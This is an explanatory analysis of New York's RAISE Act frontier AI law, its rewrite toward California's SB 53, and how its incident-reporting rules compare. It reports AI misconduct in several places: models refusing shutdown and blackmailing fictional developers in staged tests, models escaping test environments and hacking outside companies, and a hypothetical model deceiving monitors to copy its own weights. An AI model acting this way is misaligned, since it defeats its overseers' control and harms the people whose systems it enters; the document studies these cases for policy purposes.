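Jake Blumencranz, from Long Island, asked about the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. If an AI system brought down a plane with 87 people aboard, that would not be a critical harm, but a crash that killed 110 would be. Bores replied that ordinary law already dealt with liability after a disaster, while the bill covered what developers had to plan for in advance and was meant to limit that planning to extreme cases. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said. Blumencranz concluded that the number was "a little arbitrary".

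The threshold was arbitrary, as any such number must be, but it does less harm in a planning rule than it would in a rule about compensation. A company that stops its model from crashing an airliner with 110 people aboard has very likely protected a smaller one too.

Some members raised dangers the bill did not address. Brian Maher asked whether a person who sorted a list of companies by name in Excel might face penalties for discrimination, since surnames can reveal ethnicity. Bores said no, because the bill created no new right to sue, Excel's sorting was not artificial intelligence, let alone a frontier model, and the bill had no clauses on bias. He added that bias was a real problem, but one for other legislation to address. Lester Chang could see AI being used for scams and for stealing secrets. "But I don't see deaths," he said. Bores answered that he was more concerned about bioterrorism,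 and that he looked forward to what AI could do for cyber defence.

Bioterrorism was also his main answer when Michael Novakhov asked what the bill was supposed to prevent. He added that models had sometimes refused to be shut down and had even blackmailed developers. Both claims were based on staged tests, and the blackmail victims were fictional.

Mary Beth Walsh asked whether a federal law would be better. Bores agreed that it would, and said the state bill would help AI development in New York. Daniel Norber worried that the legislature would frighten people with visions of *Terminator 2*, and asked whether existing federal agencies could handle the matter. Bores said that was a question for whichever party controlled those agencies, which in June 2025 was Norber's own Republican Party. His reply also fitted the sponsors' argument that Washington would not act in time.

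Bores told members more than once that even an opposition memo had put the cost of compliance at one full-time employee. He almost certainly meant Rinehart's article for AEI, which describes first-year compliance as "effectively requiring a full-time employee."

Bores took the one reassuring phrase from an article that argued the opposite. The figure came from Rinehart's chatbot estimates, and Rinehart presented their wide spread as evidence that nobody knew what the law would cost. He had also warned that official estimates for such bills tend to be too optimistic. It is fair, though, to use an opponent's estimate against him, and the true burden of the passed bill might have been lower, because this estimate covered a version that still included the audit.

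The Assembly passed the bill the same day with bipartisan support, and its sponsors there included Republicans such as Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis. Zeff (2025), in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, called the result a win for an AI safety movement that had been losing ground while Silicon Valley and the Trump administration put speed first.

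## Why did Governor Hochul want the bill rewritten, and how was the deal reached?

Hochul said publicly that she wanted the RAISE Act rewritten because the passed bill was too vague and because New York and California should hold AI companies to the same standard. Some of the bill's supporters suspected that money from the technology industry mattered more, but their evidence was mostly timing. She first proposed California's SB 53 almost word for word, and ten days later she settled for a version of it with several stricter terms.

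### Lobbying from June to November

For months after the vote, opponents urged Hochul to veto or weaken the bill. The most active was the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the network had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York that year. It had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, one of which promised "hyperlocal activation services", such as recruiting residents and organising petitions. It also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the act, which were shown more than six million times.

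The sponsors later wrote that opponents had spent "millions". Transformer's figure is much lower, but it covers only one group.

Andreessen Horowitz also published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), which argued that bills like those in California and New York risked breaching the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade. The paper called for Congress to govern the national AI market and for states to police harmful uses within their borders.

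Bores thought some opponents had never tried to improve the bill. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, he said he had sent drafts to all the major developers in August and December 2024 and received detailed edits both times. He told Transformer that the groups that had declined to negotiate over the wording included Californian venture capital firms, and that they were now among those spending the most to kill the bill.

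Newsom's signing of SB 53 in September changed the negotiations because opponents of the RAISE Act could now offer Hochul a finished alternative. New York's legislature had already voted on the RAISE Act when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in July that the Californian senator Scott Wiener had just proposed adding transparency rules for frontier developers to SB 53. Some of the RAISE Act's supporters later described it as an attempt to build on SB 53, which gets the order wrong.

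In October, people close to the process told Transformer that a veto was unlikely now that California had acted, but they worried that Hochul would weaken the bill. Bores said a federal law would be best, but that "the optimal version is one that exists".

Opponents also campaigned against Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In November, the super PAC Leading the Future named him as its first target. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported the bill, Leading the Future's backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC had $100 million in pledges, and its first attack ads ran in the second week of December, while Hochul was deciding what to do about the bill.

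### The governor's draft and Trump's order

On 9 December, the day the Senate delivered the bill, Hochul sent lawmakers a marked-up copy with the entire text crossed out. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the replacement was California's SB 53 "with minimal changes". Most accounts of the draft came from anonymous people, several of whom plainly disliked it. But a Bloomberg Government reporter who had seen the document confirmed in *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) that it closely mirrored the California law.

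The draft removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. According to a source in Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), it also removed the duty to report security incidents. That was probably an overstatement, since Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that the draft gave companies 15 days to report an incident unless someone was at imminent risk of death. SB 53 has the same rule.

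On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He created a task force to sue states whose laws conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so New York's immediate risks were a lawsuit and lost grants.

Hochul knew Trump's order was coming when she sent her redline. He had announced it earlier that week, and he signed it two days after she sent the draft. On 8 December she told reporters it would be "devastating" if Washington removed states' ability to protect their citizens. WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025) also reported that she acknowledged the order was part of her decision-making.

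### The stalemate and the settlement

When the talks began, the governor's message was "Take it or leave it", according to one of Lapowsky's sources. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that she had threatened a veto if lawmakers refused the Californian text. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* reported that she treated her draft as her best offer, while legislators felt they could not accept a bill weakened that much.

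Dozens of parents urged Hochul to sign the bill with few changes. One of them, Mary Rodee, lost her teenage son to suicide in 2021 after an online extortion scam. She asked WSHU why technology companies "get to fight safety protocols." Neither the original bill nor the amended version dealt with the kind of harm her son suffered, but she objected to the companies having so much say over the rules they would have to follow.

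Hochul had until 20 December to act, and she signed on the 19th. The sponsors had accepted California's text as the base and won several changes to it. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. Their safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how they handled risks, whereas the governor's draft had required only a description of how they approached them. Repeat violations could cost up to $3 million, and a new state office would oversee the law.

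The sponsors did not get back the ban on unsafe releases or the passed bill's method of deciding which companies it covered, which was based on their spending on computing power. The governor's test used revenue, so it could miss a well-funded company that had trained a powerful model but sold very little.

### The reasons each side gave

Hochul's approval memorandum is the most formal statement of her reasons. In a passage that Berman and Oberfield quote, she wrote that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity". In the rest of the memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine reproduced, she wrote that she had agreed on "certain clarifications" with the legislature. Under these, developers would publish safety frameworks with "standardized criteria", and a new office would receive their incident reports. If someone unconnected with a developer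 had modified its model, the developer could describe the limits of what it knew about an incident.

The complaint about vagueness was reasonable, because the passed bill did not specify how much risk was "unreasonable". Lobbyists had made the same point to Hochul about the ban on unsafe releases. But she could have asked lawmakers to define the term. Removing the ban was a change of policy, and "clarifications" greatly understates the replacement of the whole article. The provision about modified models was much closer to a clarification, and it addressed a real worry among developers of open models.

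Hochul made the argument about California in her press release, where she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The quoted passages of the memorandum don't mention California.

The technology companies that commented publicly liked the uniformity. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, had argued before the signing that copying SB 53 would create "a de facto national standard", because every major technology company is in both states. She called alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). According to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single federal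 standard but called the combination of the two state laws "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic also expressed support, and both companies said having similar laws in two large state economies was good for policy overall.

The sponsors had different reasons for accepting the deal. In the New York State Senate's announcement, they stressed the terms that went beyond California's law and warned again that there was little time to act. Gounardes said the law showed that innovation and safety "don't have to be at odds". Bores said the negotiators had "raised the floor" for AI safety laws and defeated attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill.

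### Did political money influence Hochul?

Reporters suggested motives that Hochul never gave. Dayen reported that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, had recently held a fundraiser for her, as had Tech:NYC. One of Lapowsky's sources said their "gut reaction" was that "the super PAC scared her". Dayen's sources thought she had left the bill waiting to extract as much as possible from both sides.

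Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Transformer that campaign donations "have no impact on government decisions". Politicians usually say this, so the denial is weak evidence, but the case that donations swayed Hochul isn't strong either. Supporters of the bill also raised money for her, so it is hard to say which donations would have determined the result. Lapowsky reported that a fundraiser held by Bores brought in $250,000. The delay also has an innocent explanation, because New York governors routinely wait months before asking the legislature to send them a bill it has passed.

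The draft itself is better evidence. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had said during negotiations that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, yet Hochul ignored those preferences in her draft. She therefore doesn't appear to have been copying the local lobby's requests. The draft is consistent with her wanting California's text because it was California's, but also with her trying to satisfy investors who disliked the bill far more than Tech:NYC did, and the public record can't rule out either explanation.

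Leading the Future continued its campaign against Bores after the signing and spent about $8 million, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026. A separate super PAC had spent $10 million supporting Lasher, so the result can't be credited to the AI industry alone. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also warned against calling the race a simple victory for AI money. Bores had complained, according to Newsday, that the spending would deter other lawmakers, but Illinois legislators passed a stricter law the same year.

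### The case for copying California

The main argument was that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state. Laws with different definitions require separate legal advice and compliance systems, and the cost grows as more states pass their own. Bores partly agreed, telling Tech Brew that it would be "not good" for fifty states to have fifty different rules forever.

But a company can follow two different laws if they don't contradict each other. If California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows three, a company that reports within three days satisfies both. California's law didn't require anyone to release a dangerous model, so New York's ban on unsafe releases didn't conflict with it. Uniformity is a good argument for shared definitions and forms, but a poor one for dropping the ban. Hochul's complaint about vagueness better explains why the ban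 was dropped.

A second argument was that matching laws would be easier to defend against the federal government. Trump had attacked "50 discordant" state standards, and that complaint is somewhat weaker if the largest technology states have the same rules. Matching rules also help under the dormant Commerce Clause, because New York's law adds little burden for a company that already follows the same rule in California.

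Aligning the act with California's SB 53 offers less protection against a First Amendment challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to argue that forcing companies to publish safety frameworks is "compelled speech". Moving the act towards SB 53's disclosure rules made it rely more on the duties most exposed to that argument. A ruling against one state's law would also endanger the other's.

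The third argument was that Hochul would sign. She could veto the bill, and a weaker law protects people better than a stronger bill that never takes effect. This was probably the sponsors' best reason for compromising. But because the argument depends on her veto power, it explains why Bores should accept her terms without showing that she was right to insist on them.

### The case against copying California

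Lapowsky pointed out that SB 53 already applied to the large developers New York wanted to regulate. When states copy one another's privacy laws, each new law gives rights to residents who lacked them, but a New York copy of SB 53 would mostly repeat duties the companies already had. Its main effect would be to let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of her sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

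That criticism fit the governor's first draft, but it is too harsh for the settlement, which included several duties and powers that California's law lacked. A second enforcer is also useful, because one attorney general may act when another doesn't.

More fundamentally, Bores objected that states should be free to try different rules. He told Tech Brew that states are "laboratories of democracy", where bad policies fade and the best may become federal law. He noted that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774, and that the state regularly revises its laws. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

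If every state copies the first one to act, nobody learns whether a stricter rule would have worked. A ban on unsafe releases might have stopped a dangerous model, or it might have led to years of lawsuits over the meaning of "unreasonable". New York would have been a good place to find out, though the companies would have borne much of the cost.

Dayen thought the rewrite could make federal preemption unnecessary, because companies would get most of what they wanted from Trump if they could persuade each state to adopt the same mild law.

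### Watered down, or the strongest law in the country?

City & State called the result "watered down" in its headline. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the law did not go substantively further than California's SB 53, and called the penalties "modest". But Gounardes told City & State it was credible to call it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said the negotiators had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

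Both descriptions are largely right because they use different starting points. The settlement was much weaker than the bill lawmakers had passed, but somewhat stricter than California's SB 53. Gounardes's claim needs qualifying because SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI companies, while New York relies on its general labour law to do so. But he and Bores had moved the governor a fair distance from her first offer, and they could reasonably say so.

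### What Illinois did with the shared standard

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the Californian and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This is good evidence for Samuels's prediction of a de facto national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states had about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

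Events in Illinois also supported Bores's view that states would build on one another's laws. Lawmakers there chose New York's 72-hour deadline over California's 15 days, and New York's $3 million maximum for repeat violations over California's $1 million. If New York had accepted Hochul's first draft, they would not have had those New York terms to follow.

Illinois lawmakers then went further by requiring an annual independent audit, which New York's lawmakers had dropped. The industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, much as the Consumer Technology Association had argued in New York. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, most of the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

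Lawyers disagreed about what to call the result. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". The second description seems more accurate, because a company can build one compliance system on the common definitions and add an audit for Illinois. But the rules are uniform only for frontier models. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes the wider patchwork as several separate ones, on subjects such as algorithmic pricing, and copying SB 53 did not change those.

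Hochul did not want uniformity in every area. In January 2026, less than a month after signing the RAISE Act, she proposed new rules on age verification and on chatbot features for children (Axios, *Spotlight on New York*, 2026).

### The federal accord and Hochul's "kill switch"

Aligning state laws with one another did not end the federal campaign against them. In June 2026 the Trump administration was offering to support online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Three large states had similar frontier AI laws by September, but a White House official still told Newsday that month that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation.

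On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies now had a common set of national promises, but no state or federal official could fine them for breaking one. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act partly because he thought companies had failed to live up to the spirit of voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. The accord therefore gave states little reason to abandon their own laws, though because it includes audits, the companies that signed it will find it harder to call audits unworkable.

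Hochul had meanwhile become keener on regulation. On 21 September she said New York might look into requiring an AI "kill switch", which would let a company or the government turn off a model in an emergency. She called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Bores and Gounardes stood beside her at the press conference. The same day, Clark (2026), in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*, reported on a new state bill that would extend the RAISE Act's safeguards.

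Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called this "a significant about-face". Her position had changed in substance, since she had found Bores's bill too broad even though it had no shutdown requirement. But Newsom had recently proposed kill switches too, so in both years Hochul was moving towards California's position. She also had new evidence. AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and executives at several major AI companies had called for an industry-wide slowdown.

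Her change of mind weakens the case for treating SB 53 as a settled standard. The deal gave the companies a common starting point, but not the lasting certainty they had asked for. Within a year, Illinois had added audits, and the governors of California and New York were considering shutdown powers that neither state's law contained.

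## Which duties changed, and how close is the amended act to California's SB 53?

The amended act that Hochul and the sponsors agreed on replaced the passed bill entirely. Most of its text comes from California's SB 53, which it follows clause by clause in its definitions and main duties. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a few duties and powers of its own, but it dropped the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It also shortened the list of reportable incidents so much that the AI break-ins of summer 2026 would probably not have been covered.

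The table compares the passed bill, as reproduced by AGORA, with AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the chapter amendment published by the New York State Senate.

| Subject | Passed bill | SB 53 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
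| Deploying a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty | No such duty |
| Safety framework | Must describe "reasonable" protections | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Report with each new model | No such duty | Required, with summaries of risk assessments | Same as SB 53 |
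| False statements | Banned in or about required documents, if the developer knows | Banned on catastrophic risk generally, unless reasonable and in good faith | Same as SB 53 |
| Risk from internal use | Deployment rules covered much internal use | Summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
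| Whistleblowers | No provision | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No provision |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Incidents that put lives in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |

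### A broader definition of harm

In the Assembly debate, Jake Blumencranz gave the example of a plane crash that kills 87 people. That crash could count under the amended act, because the threshold is now more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The disaster must still come about in particular ways. The amended act lists three:

- a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
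- a model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- a model evades the control of its developer or user.

The third is new, because the passed bill mentioned evading control only as something a developer had to test for. The second is narrower than before. The passed bill covered almost any serious crime, including arson, but arson by a model would now count only if it also fitted one of the listed categories. The amended act also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

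The bill originally counted harm caused by another person, such as a terrorist, only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Lawmakers dropped that test, and it is now enough that those activities would "materially contribute" to a foreseeable disaster. The new test is easier to apply to biological weapons, the danger Bores emphasised most in the debate.

The amended act defines harm more broadly overall than the passed bill did, but less depends on the definition. It now mainly determines what a company has to write about, whereas before it determined which models the company was not allowed to deploy.

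### From a ban to a plan

The passed bill required a large developer to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred it from deploying a model that would create such a risk. A company could therefore follow its own safety plan fully and still break the law if its model created such a risk. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, which might have stopped a release.

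The ban also covered a company's own use of a model, because the passed bill defined "deploy" to include such use, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating that model. The ban therefore seems to have covered using one model to help build the next. Under the amended act, a company deploys a model only when it makes the model available to someone else.

The amended act has neither rule. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Releasing a model that the developer knows to be dangerous breaks this law only if the release goes against the framework.

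The framework must cover ten subjects, which both laws list in the same order. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions the company takes when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights. The act does not set the thresholds or specify which precautions are good enough.

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes committee amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The delay was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. California's final law requires no audit.

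There is a reasonable case for letting companies write their own rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says SB 53 relies on AI companies to design their precautions because they have much of the relevant expertise, and has government bodies check their claims. The evidence this produces should help lawmakers write better rules later. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

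The approach works only if someone checks the companies, and the act lost both checks that Bores had counted on. Lawmakers removed the outside audit before the vote, and the chapter amendment removed the requirement that the plan be reasonable. A weak framework can now satisfy the act, as long as it covers all ten subjects in detail and the company follows it.

The amended act still covers Bores's example of a company that skips a safety test because it is behind its rivals. If the company's framework promises the test, skipping it is a violation, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model was unreasonably dangerous. This is an advantage over the passed bill, under which the attorney general and the company might have spent years arguing about the word "unreasonable".

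But the company could change its framework first. When a developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could apparently drop the test, release the model and explain why a few weeks later. The bill the legislature passed also let companies revise their plans, but a revised plan still had to describe reasonable protections, and the ban on dangerous deployments applied regardless.

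California has already seen a dispute about a company's own promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation, which is not a court finding, shows that outsiders can compare a published promise with what a company does. It also gives other companies a reason to promise less. New York's requirement to describe precautions "in detail" makes it harder to be vague, though the precautions described can still be modest.

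### What developers must publish and what the state can see

The public will learn more about test results under the amended act than it would have under the passed bill. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The passed bill required companies to record their test results but did not require them to publish those results.

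The passed bill required companies to keep records with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. A summary is much less useful to someone who wants to check the work, because without such records an investigator may have trouble telling whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or an easy test.

The amendments also removed the attorney general's right, under the passed bill, to request a copy of a company's safety plan with almost nothing redacted. The amended act requires a company to explain its redactions and keep the redacted text for five years, but no section entitles the state to see that text on request. The attorney general might still get it during a lawsuit.

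The rule on false statements became stricter in most respects. The passed bill banned *knowingly* false or misleading statements in or about the documents it required. The amended act covers any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a chief executive's interview as well as to a system card. A company can defend a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so honest carelessness, which might have been an excuse under the passed bill, no longer is. But the amended act doesn't mention omissions, which the passed bill covered directly. A company that reports four good test results and leaves out a fifth, bad one could still face a claim that its overall statement was misleading.

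Under the amended act, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless the developer and the state agree on another schedule. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, which no major developer was doing in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

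California's law puts the duty to send these summaries in its transparency section. New York's drafters moved the duty to the reporting section, but the clause that keeps the summaries out of public records still mistakenly refers to the transparency section. A court would probably read the clause as the drafters intended.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 is clearly stronger than the amended act on whistleblowers. It protects employees who report certain concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

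These protections cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A marketing manager who came across a frightening memo would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the version in the state's published statutes, has ten sections, and none deals with whistleblowers, so all whistleblowers in New York have to rely on general law. Because following the framework is now a legal duty, Section 740 of the Labor Law should protect an engineer who reports that the company is ignoring it. But New York doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel, and an engineer who complains that the framework itself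 is too weak would have a harder case.

### What New York added to SB 53

When Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, the sponsors used the New York State Senate's announcement to list the protections that New York would have and California did not. They were describing an agreement, since the chapter amendment did not yet exist as a bill, but most of the list turned out to be accurate.

**New York requires faster reports than California, based on reasonable belief.** California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start earlier, when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened. This makes it harder for lawyers to study the evidence for a month before calling something an incident. The amendments kept both the deadline and the reasonable-belief rule from the passed bill.

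The claim that safety plans must be described in detail is also right. The change from "approaches" to "handles" may also help, because a company can have an approach to a problem without having done anything about it. But the list of subjects the plans must cover is the same.

New York allows incident reports to be shared with a wider range of government bodies than California does, but not with the wider public, since both states exempt the reports from their public records laws. California allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". New York allows its office to send them to "other governmental entities", which could include another state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already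 use. New York's office also has more freedom to share, because it "may" consider risks such as the loss of trade secrets, while Californian officials must "strongly consider" them.

The amended act creates an office that must report annually, and it sets higher fines for repeat violations. California has no dedicated office like this, and its maximum fine is lower. It does have an annual report on incidents, first due on 1 January 2027, a year before New York's. New York's report will cover more, including recommended changes to the act. The sponsors said the office would "publish" the report, but the act only requires the office to send it to the governor and legislative leaders.

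The sponsors do not mention one useful addition. Both states may let a developer meet its reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, but New York also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report. Without that rule, New York might have to ask the federal government about incidents at companies based in the state.

A clarification promised in Hochul's approval memorandum seems to have been dropped. The new article has no clause on incidents involving models that outsiders have modified. The closest provision, also in SB 53, allows any developer to amend its report after learning more.

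### Which incidents must a company report?

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' clearest win in the negotiations, but it applies only once something qualifies as a "critical safety incident". Here New York took California's definition word for word. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
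- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first three require actual harm. The passed bill covered harm too, but it also covered near misses that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Aviation regulators similarly collect reports of near misses to learn about dangers before a crash happens. The amended act mostly drops this approach.

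The new definition is broader in one respect. If a company loses control of a model and one person is injured, it must file a report, even if nothing suggests a danger to anyone else. Under the passed bill, the company could have argued that a single injury was no evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties.

#### Stolen weights

Suppose hackers copy the weights of a frontier model from a company's servers, and the company notices the next morning. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody knows who the hackers are or what they want.

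Under the passed bill, a company whose model weights were stolen would probably have had to tell the state within 72 hours. Paragraph (b) of the definition of "safety incident" listed theft of weights and unauthorised access to them, but the theft also had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It would meet that test if the company's own tests had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon when its refusals were removed, because thieves can remove refusals. For a weaker model, the company could argue that the theft was only a commercial loss.

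Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the theft, because the first paragraph of the definition covers a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". None of the other paragraphs covers it. Even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, their theft by human hackers would not be a catastrophe of the kind the law describes, because the model itself did nothing.

The amended act has the same words in the same place, so New York would not receive a report either. The company would have to report the theft only if someone later died or was injured as a result, and it would then have 72 hours to do so. By then the theft might be a year old, and police and other companies could have made better use of an earlier report.

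If the model had instead copied its own weights out of the company by deceiving the people monitoring it, the event could be reportable in both states, because the fourth paragraph requires no injury.

An earlier version of California's bill was broader. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described similar triggers in both states' bills, including an unauthorised person gaining access to model weights. The version California enacted that September required death or injury, and New York copied that requirement. SB 53's whistleblower chapter still has a broader definition, which includes access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. But that definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and it doesn't require anyone to file a report.

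A company's own framework could partly close the gap. Every framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promised in its framework to tell the government about any theft of weights, breaking that promise would violate the amended act, but this would not bind companies that made no such promise.

#### A test that reached real companies

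The second case happened several times in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

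No New York reporting duty was in force that summer, but the three texts can be applied to the incident. Two paragraphs of the passed bill might cover it. Paragraph (a) covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", but a company could reply that its testers had asked the model to hack. Paragraph (c), on the critical failure of technical controls, fits better because the barrier between the test and the internet had failed.

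A cautious company would probably have reported the break-ins within 72 hours. The company could still argue that they did little damage and so were no evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but this argument seems weak. The passed bill counted serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention as one route to critical harm, and here models had entered real systems without anyone intending them to.

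Under SB 53, by contrast, Anthropic had no duty, on its own account, to report these incidents to California as critical safety incidents. The first paragraph of the law's definition doesn't apply because no outsider took the models' weights. The second covers catastrophes, which can include a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, but only if the attack actually killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage. The third requires a death or injury. The fourth requires deception of the developer, and Anthropic found no concealment.

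In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said it had been a mistake to settle for SB 53, the narrower of the two.

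The result would almost certainly be the same under the amended act as under SB 53, because the four paragraphs are identical and the 72-hour deadline makes no difference if nothing triggers it. New York's courts don't have to follow California's reading, but it's hard to see how they could find an injury or a deception where there was none.

The state might hear about such an incident in other ways. If the company assessed what the break-ins meant for catastrophic risk from internal use, it would have to include that assessment in a confidential summary, normally within three months, though it could dispute whether a test counts as internal use. The ban on false statements would also make it risky for the company to claim publicly that its models could not get out of its test environments.

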